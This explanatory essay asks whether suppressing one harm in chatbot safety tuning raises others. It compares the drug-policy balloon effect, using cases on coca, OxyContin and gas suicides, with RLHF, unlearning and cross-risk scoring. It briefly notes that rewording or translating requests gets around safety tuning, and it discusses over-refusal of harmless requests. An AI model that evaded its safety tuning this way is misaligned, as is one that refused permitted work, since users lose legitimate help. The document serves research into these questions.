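# The balloon effect and chatbot safety tuning: does suppressing one harm raise others?

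## What the balloon effect claims, and how chatbot risks are tuned

The balloon effect is a claim about drug policy that when authorities suppress an illegal activity in one place, it grows elsewhere by about as much, just as a squeezed balloon bulges at the other end. The usual example is coca, the shrub whose leaves yield cocaine. Cultivation in Peru and Bolivia collapsed in the late 1990s, and new fields in Colombia replaced it. The image is still in use. The economist Miron (2026) quotes Europol's acting chief, Jürgen Ebner, warning of a "waterbed effect" as traffickers respond to tighter checks at major ports with drop-offs at sea.

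Chatbot developers have reason to ask whether something similar happens when they train a model to stop producing one kind of harmful output. They then measure whether that kind has become rarer, but a harm they did not measure may have become more common. The comparison with drugs has to be made carefully before any evidence can test it, because the balloon effect has stronger and weaker versions and because chatbots differ from smugglers.

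### The metaphor and its two versions

Windle and Farrell (2012), in *Popping the Balloon Effect*, spell out the parts of the metaphor in order to criticise it. The size of the balloon is the size of the drug trade, the air inside is the volume of production, and the squeeze is law enforcement. Squeezing one part makes another swell by the same amount. They call this a hydraulic model because the amount of air never changes. On a strict reading, it predicts that enforcement achieves no net reduction.

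Suppose an intervention lowers the activity at its target by *x* and raises it elsewhere by *y*. Under the strict balloon effect, *y* = *x*. If *y* is between zero and *x*, some of the activity has moved, but the intervention still reduces the total by *x* − *y*. If *y* is negative, activity has also fallen outside the target, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

People who invoke the balloon effect often make a weaker claim than *y* = *x*. Windle and Farrell quote a policy group that describes the "constant tendency" of drug crops to pop up in new areas. This describes the direction of the effect but not its size, so one can accept it and still think that eradication reduces the total.

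In a more pessimistic version, the "expanding balloon", *y* exceeds *x*. On this account, police mostly catch the inept traffickers, while the capable ones gain market share and profits, leaving the trade larger and better run than before. Windle and Farrell find a clear statement of this in Seccombe's 1995 study of opium control in Pakistan, which concluded that efforts to cut supply also promoted more dangerous forms of drugs. They do not examine the details of that case, but they doubt the general story. Traffickers had reasons for choosing their first route, and switching to a new one requires time, money and contacts. Some organisations will fold, and others will carry on at a lower level.

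Neither version is very clear about what moves. *Displacement effects of supply‐reduction policies in Latin America* (Garzon Vergara, 2016) reserves "balloon effect" for the movement of an activity to another location and uses "cockroach effect" for the movement of criminal groups to another territory. A similar distinction is useful for chatbots, where a model may begin to produce a different harm or a user may take the same request to a different model.

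### Kinds of displacement

Displacement, the broader term, means a rise in harm outside an intervention's target that the intervention itself causes. The rise may offset only part of the reduction in the targeted harm. The same concern arises outside drug policy. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 12*, people who fit window locks or put cameras in car parks meet the objection that they only move crime around.

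The criminologist Thomas Reppetto sorted displacement into five types in 1976. Windle and Farrell rename his "territorial" type "spatial" and his "functional" type "crime-switch". They also credit Barr and Pease (1990), in *Crime Placement, Displacement, and Deflection*, with another type, in which a new offender takes up the opportunity an arrested one leaves behind. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* calls this replacement instead, because displacement refers to changes offenders make so they can keep offending. In the table below, the drug examples follow Windle and Farrell, and the right-hand column is only an analogy, which is strained in places.

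| Type | Drug example | Possible chatbot counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial (Reppetto's "territorial") | Dealers move to other street corners | The same harm in another language or setting |
| Temporal | Street dealing moves to other hours | No close one; perhaps a later turn in a long conversation |
| Tactical | Traffickers change how they hide a shipment | A reworded request |
| Target | Dealers look for different customers | Harm to another group of users |
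| Crime-switch (Reppetto's "functional") | Traffickers switch to another drug | Another harm category |
| Offender (or replacement) | A new courier takes an arrested one's place | Another user or another model |

Windle and Farrell's own list has ten types. It adds changes that begin before enforcement or outlast it, and effects on the whole market, such as a price rise that draws in new growers. Real cases also combine types. Hesseling's *Displacement*, a review of 55 publications, reports a Dutch study of drug dealers in two Amsterdam streets. The dealers warned each other of undercover officers by radio, changed their locations and hours in response, and used disguises and foreign languages so the police would not recognise them.

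The crime-switch row of the table covers the question of whether suppressing one harm raises others. Rewording or translating a request is a familiar way around a chatbot's safety tuning, but it leaves the category of harm unchanged. The crime-switch analogy is looser than it looks in the table. A trafficker who switches from cannabis to cocaine keeps the same boats, contacts and desire for money. It is not obvious what stays the same when a model stops explaining how to build a weapon and starts leaking telephone numbers.

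### How developers tune a chatbot

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. These probabilities depend on a vast number of adjustable values called parameters. In a long first stage called pretraining, developers adjust the parameters until the model predicts ordinary text well. The model can then continue a threat as fluently as a recipe. Further training turns it into an assistant. IBM's *What is LLM alignment?* lists the usual aims of this training as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which the AI developer Anthropic outlined in 2021. Safety tuning is the part of this training that makes a harmful kind of output less likely.

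The simplest method is supervised training on examples. Developers collect requests paired with good answers, including polite refusals of dangerous requests, and train the model to make those answers more likely.

In preference training, a person or another model compares two responses to the same request and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a scoring model to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot to earn higher scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the scoring model and adjusts the chatbot to make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The gap between the two can widen even as the chosen response itself becomes less likely, which researchers call likelihood displacement.

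*Alignment Tampering* (2026) points to two limits of RLHF. Comparisons record which response is better but not why, and the model being trained generates the responses. Suppose a rater prefers a courteous refusal to curt instructions for picking a lock. The data don't show whether the rater preferred it for the courtesy or the refusal, and training may strengthen both. If the courteous answers also tend to agree with the user, training may strengthen that too. In this way, training can have unintended effects on other harms.

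Unlearning aims to remove what a model has learned instead of discouraging the model from using it. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety version as selectively erasing hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, while keeping the model generally useful. A privacy version targets the influence of sensitive data. The paper also covers model editing, which alters the internal components that propagate a stereotype, and differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any single training example can influence the model's output.

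A model has no separate set of parameters for each harm, so when a developer uses any of these methods to reduce one harm, the change may affect the others.

### How evaluators score harm by category

Detecting such an effect requires measuring more than one harm. A risk dimension is a category of harm that evaluators measure separately. Meng and colleagues use nine, covering safety, fairness and privacy, and describe a model *M* by a list of scores, R(*M*) = (*r*₁, …, *r*₉), in which a higher number always means more risk. A defence aimed at a target risk *t* turns *M* into a new model *M*ᵈ. Evaluators usually compare *r*ₜ before and after the defence, but Meng and colleagues compare all the other scores too. They call the defence's effect on a non-target risk a cross-risk interaction. They use the size of the change and a statistical test to classify each interaction as a conflict (the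 other risk rises), a synergy (it falls) or inconclusive.

The scores are of different kinds. The toxicity score is the average grade that an automatic rater gives the model's replies. The misuse score is the share of harmful instructions that the model does not refuse. Bias agreement is the rate at which the model endorses stereotyped sentences. The privacy measures range from how well the model understands privacy norms to how much training data it leaks. One of the nine, over-refusal, is a side effect of safety work in which the model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

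Over-refusal can look like a balloon effect in the scores even when no risk has shifted from one harm to another. Meng and colleagues score misuse and over-refusal with the same refusal detector, once on harmful prompts and once on harmless ones. A model that refused everything would therefore get the best possible score for misuse and the worst possible for over-refusal. Over-refusal is a real problem for users, but this trade-off is a poor guide to whether reducing, say, toxicity would worsen privacy.

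### Earlier uses of the comparison

As of December 2026, no published work appears to apply the balloon effect by name to safety tuning or categories of chatbot harm. The comparison joins separate literatures in criminology and machine learning, and nobody has tested it as a single hypothesis.

The nearest use of the name concerns something harmless, the tendency of language models to give the same few names, such as Elara and Elias, to the people in their stories. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) generated 44,782 stories with 20 models and measured the probability that two characters drawn at random share a name. They split that probability into a part due to names that were already common in a model's untreated output and a part due to new ones. When they gave each model a list of its 20 most common names and told it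 not to use them, the part due to old names fell from 0.0703 to 0.0021, but new names began to repeat, such as "Hemlock" in stories by Google's Gemma. The paper calls this the balloon effect.

By the study's own figures, though, the ban removed most of the repetition. The total fell from about 0.073 to about 0.016, of which new names contributed 0.0142. Roughly a sixth of the repetition that the ban removed came back under other names, which is some displacement but far less than *y* = *x*. Repetition did rise in one model, Llama 3.3 70B. It seldom names its characters, but under the ban it began to do so, relying on two invented names, Zorvath and Zephyrine, and its score nearly tripled. Its starting score rests on only about 30 characters, so this is weak evidence. Most of the study's evidence also comes from instructions in the prompt. The one model whose makers had trained it to avoid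 overused names showed the same pattern, with new favourites becoming more common as the old ones faded.

Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, comes closer in subject but borrows a different idea, risk homeostasis, the theory that people given a safety device take more risks until they return to their usual level of danger. Fukui simulated groups of ten chatbot agents and varied how many had safety instructions, so this was again a test of instructions and not training. Increasing that number lowered an index of harmful group behaviour in English and raised it in Japanese. Fukui concludes that alignment hides risk without eliminating it. The result is a poor fit for the table's "another language" entry because the Japanese-speaking groups had safety instructions of their own, so the harm was not displaced from English. It is better described as a backfire, which Fukui found depended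 on the model.

### What the strict claim needs

For the strict balloon effect to hold of chatbots, four things would have to be true together:

1. Something persists after the intervention, such as a demand, a motive or a capability.
2. Something moves it from the target risk to another risk.
3. Close substitutes exist, so that it has somewhere to go.
4. The harm that appears elsewhere is as large as the harm removed.

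Persistence seems the easiest of these to grant. Users who wanted a harmful answer yesterday will mostly still want it after the model has changed. Much also survives inside the model. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) reports a growing view that alignment steers behaviour without completely removing unsafe capabilities, so a tuned model keeps much of what it absorbed in pretraining. But surviving knowledge need not produce a fixed amount of harm. A model that could explain how to make a poison but never does harms nobody by that route, and there is no evident reason it would do more harm in some other category to compensate.

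It is harder to say whether displacement requires someone to change their behaviour. Hesseling quotes the criminologist Thomas Gabor, who defines displacement as a change in offender behaviour "designed to circumvent" preventive measures or other unfavourable conditions. The Amsterdam dealers did this, and chatbot users can too. Meng and colleagues describe an attacker who gives up on direct requests for harmful help and turns to prompts that extract private data, because the defence against the first has weakened the model against the second. But tuning had already raised the privacy risk before the attacker arrived, without anyone circumventing anything. That earlier rise is displacement under the broader, causal definition but not under Gabor's. Establishing it requires measurements of the model before and after tuning, rather than observations of people changing their plans.

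From the user's side, the idea of switching between categories of harm seems weakest when we consider what counts as a substitute. Hesseling reports that offenders are most likely to move to crimes that are familiar to them or that resemble the original in what they demand and offer. Someone refused a fraudulent email can reword the request, which is an excellent substitute, but a stereotyped remark about nurses would not serve their purpose. The attacker in Meng and colleagues' example is a special case because that person is content to exploit any weakness.

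The balloon effect differs from ordinary displacement because it requires the new harm to equal the harm suppressed. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives a simple case in which a response prevents 100 crimes in the target area and 50 appear in a comparison area. Crime has moved, but the total has still fallen by 50. Counts also leave out severity, since the moved crimes may be milder or worse than those they replace, which Barr and Pease call benign and malign displacement. For chatbots, Meng and colleagues warn against comparing absolute scores across their nine dimensions, because the dimensions measure different types of behaviour. A strict test would need an estimate of net harm, the total over all risk dimensions and affected people, weighted by severity. But an average toxicity grade and a rate of leaked telephone numbers cannot be added together because they have no common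 unit.

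## The view that enforcement mostly moves drug harms elsewhere

Coca is easier to add up than chatbot harms because researchers can compare hectares in Peru with hectares in Colombia. This makes the coca trade a good place to check whether a new harm ever equals the one it replaces. In *Squeezing the balloon?*, Friesendorf (2005) calls the balloon comparison a truism of drug policy research, then disputes it over about forty pages.

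The best argument for the comparison comes from economics. Much of it is compatible with the opposing containment hypothesis, which holds that the drug trade would be larger without enforcement.

### How a higher price brings in new growers

If soldiers destroy the coca fields in one region, traffickers who bought leaf there compete for what remains, and the price rises. Coffee farmers elsewhere then decide that coca is worth the risk. Production can move easily because, as Friesendorf notes, many countries have suitable land and plenty of poor farmers. The new fields replace some of the lost supply and bring the price part of the way back down.

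How much of the eradicated coca growers elsewhere replace depends on two elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. The numbers in this example are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic. Region A grows 60,000 hectares of coca and region B grows 40,000. Eradication permanently removes *x* = 30,000 hectares from A. B's supply elasticity is 2, so a 10% higher price leads to 20% more planting. The demand elasticity is 0.2, so a 10% higher price makes buyers want 2% less.

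If the price rises by a fraction *g* and both responses are linear, B plants 40,000 × 2 × *g* = 80,000*g* more hectares, and buyers want 100,000 × 0.2 × *g* = 20,000*g* fewer. Together these must close the gap of 30,000 hectares, so *g* = 0.3. The price rises by 30%, and B plants *y* = 24,000 more hectares, which replaces four-fifths of the eradicated coca and leaves the total only 6,000 hectares lower.

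In general, if *S* is B's starting area, *D* the starting total, *η* the supply elasticity and *ε* the demand elasticity, then

*y*/*x* = *ηS* / (*ηS* + *εD*).

The share displaced reaches 100% only if buyers do not respond to the price at all, or if new growers respond without limit. It never exceeds 100%, so the expanding balloon must have some other cause.

| Supply elasticity in B | Demand elasticity | Price rise | New planting in B (ha) | Fall in total (ha) | Share displaced |
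|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 30% | 24,000 | 6,000 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 37% | 29,600 | 400 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 75% | 15,000 | 15,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 17% | 13,300 | 16,700 | 44% |

There is a good argument for a demand elasticity near 0.01, extreme as that looks. Friesendorf cites research by the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, which found that most of cocaine's value is added on American streets and very little at the farm. Suppose leaf accounts for 1% of the street price. A 37% rise in the price of leaf then adds 0.37% to the street price, which few users would notice. Even if users cut consumption by 1% for each 1% rise in the street price, the farmers' market shrinks by only 0.37%. Traffickers can pay farmers more or finance new fields.

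This argument assumes that traffickers pass the extra cost on dollar for dollar. If each middleman adds a fixed percentage instead, the street price rises in proportion to the leaf price, the demand elasticity at the farm is 1, and the share displaced drops to 44%. So the strict version of the balloon effect depends partly on how drug dealers set their margins, which no one knows well.

Some modelling supports pessimism about enforcement. Aziani (2026) describes studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which the economist Peter Reuter and others modelled cocaine smuggling from Latin America. They found that even large increases in seizures would barely affect the markets where people use the drug.

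### The Andean air bridge

Friesendorf finds it unsatisfactory to say only that demand always finds a supply. He wants to see the steps in between, so he studies the Air Bridge Denial Program, a US-backed effort that ran from the late 1980s to 2001.

In the 1980s most of the world's coca grew in Peru and Bolivia. Colombian traffickers bought coca paste, a crude extract of the leaf, in those countries, flew it home in small planes and refined it into cocaine. The programme aimed to stop the planes. American radar stations and surveillance aircraft tracked suspicious flights and passed their positions to local air forces, which forced the planes to land and shot at pilots who ignored warnings. Planners expected Peruvian farmers to lose their customers and give up coca, which would make cocaine scarcer and more expensive in the United States.

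Until 1995 all this was sporadic. The Clinton administration stopped sharing intelligence with Colombia in May 1994 because it feared liability if someone shot down the wrong plane, and large-scale interdiction resumed only after US personnel had legal protection. The first part of the plan then seemed to work. Between January and September 1995, the price of a kilo of leaf in Peru's main coca valley, the Upper Huallaga, fell from $3 to $0.40, and a kilo of paste fell from $850 to $100. The US government estimates that Friesendorf uses show that Peruvian cultivation collapsed over the next five years, while Colombian farmers planted more each year.

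| Year | Peru (hectares) | Colombia (hectares) |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 115,300 | 50,900 |
| 1996 | 94,400 | 57,200 |
| 1997 | 68,800 | 79,500 |
| 1998 | 51,000 | 101,800 |
| 1999 | 38,700 | 122,500 |
| 2000 | 34,100 | 136,200 |

Peru lost 81,200 hectares of coca and Colombia gained 85,300, which closely fits *y* = *x*. American cocaine prices and consumption stayed fairly stable in the second half of the decade, so the last part of the plan failed.

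The price of Peruvian leaf fell, though, whereas in the worked example it rose. Interdiction acted more like a tax on transport than like eradication. Pilots asked about $30,000 to fly a load out of Peru in 1994 and about $180,000 in 1997, which gave traffickers reason to want less Peruvian coca and more from nearby. Friesendorf uses the fall in price as evidence of the cause. Eradication, exhausted soil or crop disease would have made leaf scarcer and raised its price. A fall suggests that buyers had left, and both interdiction and the 1995 arrest of leading traffickers from the Colombian city of Cali gave them reason to. When Peru suspended lethal interdiction for more than a month from late November 1995, smuggling flights reportedly rose sharply.

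Some of the evidence is weaker. In one report, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the US government, estimated that a pilot facing a 12% chance of interception on each flight would have only a 46% chance of completing six (0.88 to the sixth power). Friesendorf repeats the calculation but warns that other scholars have written devastating reviews of the institute's work on interdiction. Even the basic counts are poor. At a congressional hearing in 1994, speakers gave figures ranging from 0 to 31 for the number of planes shot down over Peru.

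Friesendorf groups many other developments in the Andes under "contingent conditions". Colombian coca had already grown from 37,100 hectares in 1992 to 50,900 in 1995, before the main phase began. The breakup of the big trafficking groups in Medellín and Cali left smaller ones that had no planes to send to Peru, so they paid or threatened farmers closer to home. Rebels and paramilitaries controlled much of the Colombian countryside, where they protected and taxed the crop. In Peru, a fungus destroyed an estimated 30% of the coca in the Upper Huallaga. The defeat of the Shining Path, a Maoist rebel group, allowed the government to eradicate coca without driving farmers to support the rebels. Growing coffee was also becoming more profitable.

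Friesendorf concludes that air interdiction was necessary but not sufficient for the displacement that occurred. Without it, the industry might have changed anyway, but in other places and at other times. He still wants researchers to drop the balloon metaphor, because it implies a single cause. "Necessary" seems a little strong for one case without a comparison, and Friesendorf calls his own account a plausibility argument.

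The other causes also make the near match between 81,200 and 85,300 an unreliable measure of displacement. Displacement includes only the Colombian growth that the programme caused, and some of Colombia's growth would have happened anyway. The fungus and eradication on the ground caused some of Peru's decline. The growth and decline due to the programme are therefore both uncertain, and their ratio could be well below one or above it. A constant area also did not mean constant output, because better methods raised yields, particularly between 1998 and 2001.

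The metaphor also fits poorly because air in a balloon moves away from pressure, and Colombia was under heavy pressure of its own. Its police were spraying coca from the air on an unprecedented scale while the area under cultivation more than doubled. Whatever drew growers to Colombia outweighed the spraying.

### Which smuggling routes fit

Reuter reviews the evidence on trafficking routes, as opposed to crops, in a 2014 chapter of LSE IDEAS's *Ending the Drug Wars*. He assumes that smugglers want the cheapest route from source to market. Their costs include bribes, lost drugs and planes, and the extra pay couriers demand for risking prison. A crackdown raises the cost of one route, and traffic moves when another becomes cheaper.

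It may take a large crackdown to make smugglers move. A smuggler who has learned which Honduran colonels keep their word cannot use that knowledge in Costa Rica, so he may accept considerable extra risk before he leaves. Smugglers with different contacts may move sooner. On this account, displacement is often late and partial even though every smuggler seeks profit.

The case that Reuter finds most persuasive began at Schiphol airport in Amsterdam, where so many couriers were arriving from the Netherlands Antilles that the authorities ran out of cells. In December 2003 the Dutch government ordered searches of all suspected couriers on flights from the islands. Officers confiscated the cocaine they found and released couriers carrying less than three kilograms. They caught 483 couriers in the second quarter of 2004 and 17 in the third quarter of 2006. Over the same years, traffickers began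 moving large amounts of cocaine through West Africa. The UN estimated that the amount crossing the region on its way to Europe rose from 3 tons in 2004 to 47 in 2007, then fell to 18 in 2010. The timing roughly fits a shift between the two routes, and Venezuela was the main source for both, but without interviews with traffickers there is little other evidence. American officials estimated that 70% of Europe's cocaine came through West Africa in 2007, while the UN estimated 25%.

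Mexico may be a counter-example. President Felipe Calderón began a campaign against the cartels in December 2006, and more than 60,000 people died in drug-related killings during his six years in office. Trafficking and violence increased in Guatemala, Honduras and El Salvador. But almost no cocaine went straight from Central America to the United States, so the main route still ran through Mexico. Reuter suspects that traffickers moved some of their stock, or perhaps their bosses, to safer places further south. He thinks it is impossible to judge the routes out of Afghanistan, because nobody has figures on how hard the neighbouring countries tried to block them.

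Reuter's sample of cases is also skewed toward displacement, because new routes attract attention, while governments rarely publish enough about a crackdown for outsiders to notice when traffic stayed where it was. The known cases can therefore show that displacement happens, but not how often. Reuter concludes that the balloon effect has "at least a grain of truth" and that a country planning a crackdown should think about its neighbours. This is much weaker than the strict claim, even though he doubts that interdiction does much to reduce consumption.

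### Coca and cocaine in the 2020s

People who think enforcement achieves little can also point to current totals. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimates that coca covered a record 385,100 hectares in 2024, almost three times the 2014 area. UNODC's *Trends in coca cultivation and cocaine manufacture* puts 2024 cocaine output at an estimated 4,100 tons (range 3,800 to 4,700), more than four times as much as a decade earlier. Growth in the area under coca has slowed, from 35% in 2021 to 2% in 2024.

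Cocaine is plentiful in Europe too. EU member states seized a record 419 tonnes in 2023, up from 323 the year before, according to the European Union Drugs Agency's *European Drug Report 2025*. The UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC) reports in *Europe, the world's second-largest market for cocaine* that 5.5 million Europeans used the drug in 2024.

These totals reflect poorly on drug enforcement, but they do not fit the strict balloon effect either, because the trade's area almost tripled. The trade must have gained new demand or new advantages somewhere. The totals also do not show how large it would have become without enforcement.

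Figures for single countries are no easier to interpret. Colombia had 261,000 hectares of coca in 2024, 3.5% more than in 2023, according to Parada Lugo's *Colombian government reconciles with the UN, publishes 2024 report on illicit crops* (2026). *Peru bucks Andean trend of rising coca cultivation* (LatinNews, 2026) reports that cultivation also rose in Bolivia that year but fell in Peru for the third year in a row. Bolivia's area then grew from 34,000 hectares to 36,400 in 2025, according to Confirmado's *Los cultivos de hoja de coca en Bolivia se incrementaron* (2026).

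The three governments followed different policies. *The coca paradox* (Hesketh, 2025) reports that Peru forcibly destroyed about 27,000 hectares of coca in 2024, up from 23,000 the year before, while Bolivia relied on voluntary reductions. In Colombia, forced manual eradication fell by 54% between 2023 and 2024, according to the Colombian peace institute Indepaz (2026).

The changes in coca cultivation fit both the displacement view, that pressure in Peru pushes coca into neighbouring countries, and the eradication view, that coca retreats where the government destroys it and spreads where the government lets up. Choosing between them would require knowing how much coca Colombians would have planted if Peru had left its own fields alone, which no annual survey can measure. Conditions inside Colombia also matter. Indepaz reports that only three regions had more coca in 2024, with increases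 of 11% in Catatumbo, 14% in the Pacific region and 50% in the Sierra Nevada. Policy in Peru is unlikely to explain such an uneven pattern.

Colombia may soon provide a sharper test. McDermott and Garcia (2026) report in *Can A New President's Hard-Line Approach Stop the Spread of Coca* that the country's incoming president was promising in mid-2026 to restart eradication on an industrial scale. A sudden policy change in the largest coca producer would at least give researchers a date around which to look for new planting in Peru and Bolivia.

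The output figures are less reliable than the area figures. Analysts estimate potential production by multiplying the productive area by leaf yields and by the amount of cocaine that laboratories can extract. Vélez, Millan and Weintraub warn in *How Are Coca and Cocaine Measured?* against treating the result as the amount of cocaine that traffickers actually made. UNODC's *Colombia potential cocaine production increased by 53 per cent in 2023* reports that the cultivated area grew by only 10% that year. President Gustavo Petro disputed the method, and the argument delayed the next survey by 18 months. NDTV's *Global cocaine market sets new record* reports that UNODC attributed the worldwide surge in 2023 partly to updated yield data, so some of the apparent growth may be a correction to earlier estimates. Seizure figures are also hard to interpret, because seizures rise both when traffickers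 ship more and when customs officers search better.

Opium poppy cultivation, by contrast, has fallen. UNODC's *Illicit crop cultivation* puts the world area at 113,800 hectares in 2025, 63% below its level in 2022, the last year before Afghanistan enforced its ban on the crop. Three years after that crackdown, the largest on any drug crop in decades, growers elsewhere have added far less poppy than Afghanistan lost. They may yet catch up, and stockpiles or synthetic drugs may be meeting some of the demand.

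### From OxyContin to heroin

The most convincing evidence for near-complete displacement comes from a switch between drugs. Researchers can date the change behind it precisely and compare places it affected more with places it affected less, which the coca figures don't allow. OxyContin is a painkiller that releases the opioid oxycodone slowly. Many people who misused it crushed the pills and snorted or injected the powder, which gave them the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced it in the United States with a version that was hard to crush or dissolve.

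Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before the reformulation. All states received the new pill at the same time, but it had more effect where more people had been misusing the old one. In those states, OxyContin misuse fell most and heroin deaths rose most, as expected if the new pill pushed people towards heroin. They attribute as much as 80% of the threefold rise in American heroin deaths after 2010 to the reformulation.

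In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) used a statistical method that searches for the month in which a trend changes. They found that opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010 and heroin deaths began to climb the following month. Heroin deaths climbed faster in areas where heroin and prescription opioids had been easier to get. Combined opioid and heroin deaths did not fall, because each opioid death that the reformulated pill prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

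Heroin deaths could have replaced pill deaths one for one even if only a minority of users switched, because street heroin varies in strength and so is more likely to kill than a pill with a known dose. In Barr and Pease's terms, this was malign displacement, since the number of people misusing opioids may have fallen while the harm per person rose.

Neither study is an experiment. States with a lot of OxyContin misuse may have differed in other ways, and heroin was becoming easier to buy in parts of the country for reasons unrelated to Purdue. To produce both results, an influx of heroin would have had to arrive in the right month and mostly in the right states, which is possible but unlikely. Comparisons between states are also better for measuring relative changes than national changes, so the 80% figure is less certain than the finding that the reformulation raised heroin deaths.

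The switch was so complete because demand for opioids did not fall. A person dependent on oxycodone still needed an opioid in September 2010, and heroin had much the same effect at a low price. A chatbot user who takes a refused request to another chatbot is in a similar position.

Powell and Pacula (2021) followed the same comparison between states for longer in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*. The states most exposed to the reformulation later had larger increases in deaths involving cocaine and fentanyl, a synthetic opioid far stronger than heroin. They argue that new heroin customers helped illegal markets grow, and that sellers in those markets then expanded into other drugs. If they are right, the reformulation eventually raised total overdose deaths, an example of the expanding balloon that the simple price model rules out.

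## The view that displacement is partial and benefits often spread

Criminologists who study displacement would not find the OxyContin case surprising, because it combined persistent demand with a close substitute. They argue that most offending lacks one or both of these features. When someone blocks an opportunity, many offenders commit fewer crimes, and some also leave unprotected targets alone.

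Much of the evidence for this view comes from situational crime prevention, an approach that makes particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding without trying to reform offenders.

### Why an offender may stop

Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, trace the belief that displacement is inevitable to older theories that explained crime by offenders' dispositions. If motivation alone sets the amount of crime, a new lock can change where people steal but not how much, just as squeezing a balloon moves the air inside without reducing it.

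Two later theories drop this assumption. Routine activity theory holds that the amount of crime depends as much on the supply of suitable targets, and on the people who guard them, as on the number of likely offenders. Removing some targets should therefore reduce crime without displacing it. The rational choice perspective holds that displacement is possible but depends on a close substitute. Offenders weigh reward against risk and effort, and they turn to another crime only if it offers roughly the same reward without a disproportionate increase in risk or effort.

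Offenders often have no close substitute for a crime they are prevented from committing. *The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, gives several of the following reasons. A burglar who knows one housing estate has to learn the exits and habits of another. Someone who can steal cars may not know how to pass a bad cheque. Drug dealers defend their corners against rivals who try to move in. Even a determined offender commits fewer crimes while learning a new method, and a casual shoplifter is unlikely to cross town just because the local supermarket has tightened its security. In a 1984 study by Bennett and Wright, only 43% of the burglars interviewed said they would look for another target if something stopped them. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day.

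Motorcycle thefts in Germany fell after the country introduced helmet laws, but thefts of cars and bicycles did not rise substantially in response. Clarke and Weisburd suggest that cars were harder to steal, bicycles were less useful for getting around, and neither offered the same thrill.

Drugs may be an exception. The Center expects addicted offenders to switch to other crimes that pay for their addiction. Clarke and Weisburd also cite a review of 18 police crackdowns by the criminologist Lawrence Sherman. Ten of the studies looked for displacement and four found it, all in drug markets. The drug trade, which gave the balloon effect its name, may therefore be unusually prone to it. But after a crackdown on street drug and prostitution markets in Jersey City, conditions in the surrounding areas improved too.

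### The British gas case

Suicide provides the best-known evidence that even people with a strong motive do not always switch to another method when one is removed. Domestic gas in Britain once contained poisonous carbon monoxide, which suppliers gradually removed during the 1960s and early 1970s. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, report that annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides were rising in most other European countries. Gas accounted for 40% of suicides in 1963 and almost none by 1975.

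These figures give a rough estimate of displacement. Gas suicides fell by about 2,290 (*x*) and total suicides fell by 2,021, so suicides by other methods must have risen by about 270. If the change in the gas supply caused that whole rise, *y* is about 270 and *y*/*x* is about 12%. The true share could be lower, since suicides by other methods might have risen anyway, as they did elsewhere in Europe. It could also be higher if something unrelated, such as better medical care, was reducing deaths by other methods.

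The timing supports the link with gas. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71*, found that gas suicides fell in every age and sex group as the carbon monoxide content fell. Substitution was limited, so many people who would have died in a crisis evidently lived through it. Clarke and Weisburd's explanation is that no other method was as lethal and needed as little planning.

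Evidence from other countries is less clear. In *Crime as Opportunity* (1989), Clarke and Mayhew examined Scotland and the Netherlands, where removing carbon monoxide had a smaller effect on the overall suicide rate. They argue that a general rise in suicide masked the benefit in both countries, but they could not rule out that people had switched methods.

### How benefits spread

Clarke and Weisburd go further and argue that a diffusion of benefits is common and can reach other places, people, offences and times. They attribute it to deterrence and discouragement.

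Deterrence spreads when offenders overestimate how far a measure reaches. A bus operator in the north of England put working cameras on two of its 80 double-decker buses and dummy cameras on three more. Vandalism and graffiti fell sharply across the whole fleet. The operator had taken one of the camera buses round local schools, and the cameras had helped to catch some vandals, which attracted publicity. Children knew that a camera could identify them but didn't know which buses had one.

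Car parks at the University of Surrey showed the same pattern. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, thefts and vandalism fell from 138 in the year before a camera was installed to 65 in the year after, and they fell just as much in the one car park the camera did not cover.

Discouragement works by changing the effort and reward offenders expect, not by making them fear arrest. On one British housing estate, burglars broke into homes to empty coin-fed gas and electricity meters. A prevention scheme replaced the meters only in homes that had already been burgled, but the risk of burglary fell across the estate. Burglars could no longer count on finding a meter full of cash, so trying houses at random became less worthwhile.

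Sometimes the direct effect of a measure is too small to explain the result. After Caller-ID, a device that displays a caller's number, came to parts of New Jersey, annoying phone calls fell by about 20%, although only 1% to 2% of customers had the device. Unless those customers had been getting far more than their share of these calls, most of the drop must have come from callers who were deterred because they did not know whose phone could identify them.

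This kind of deterrence depends on offenders overestimating their risk of being caught, and they may eventually notice the mistake. Some drunk-driving crackdowns lost their effect once drivers learned how small the risk was. Clarke and Weisburd think the temporary benefit may still be worth having.

Crimes can also fall together because the same people commit them. When police and others closed down a red-light area in North London, burglary and car theft declined along with prostitution, probably because some of the people who came for the sex trade had also been stealing. Clarke and Weisburd call this a side effect and reserve "diffusion" for reductions that are harder to explain, but it still reduced harm outside the target. A shared cause could likewise explain why tuning a chatbot against one harm made it less prone to another. Deterrence and discouragement would not explain this, because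 they work through what offenders believe, though they might change how users behave.

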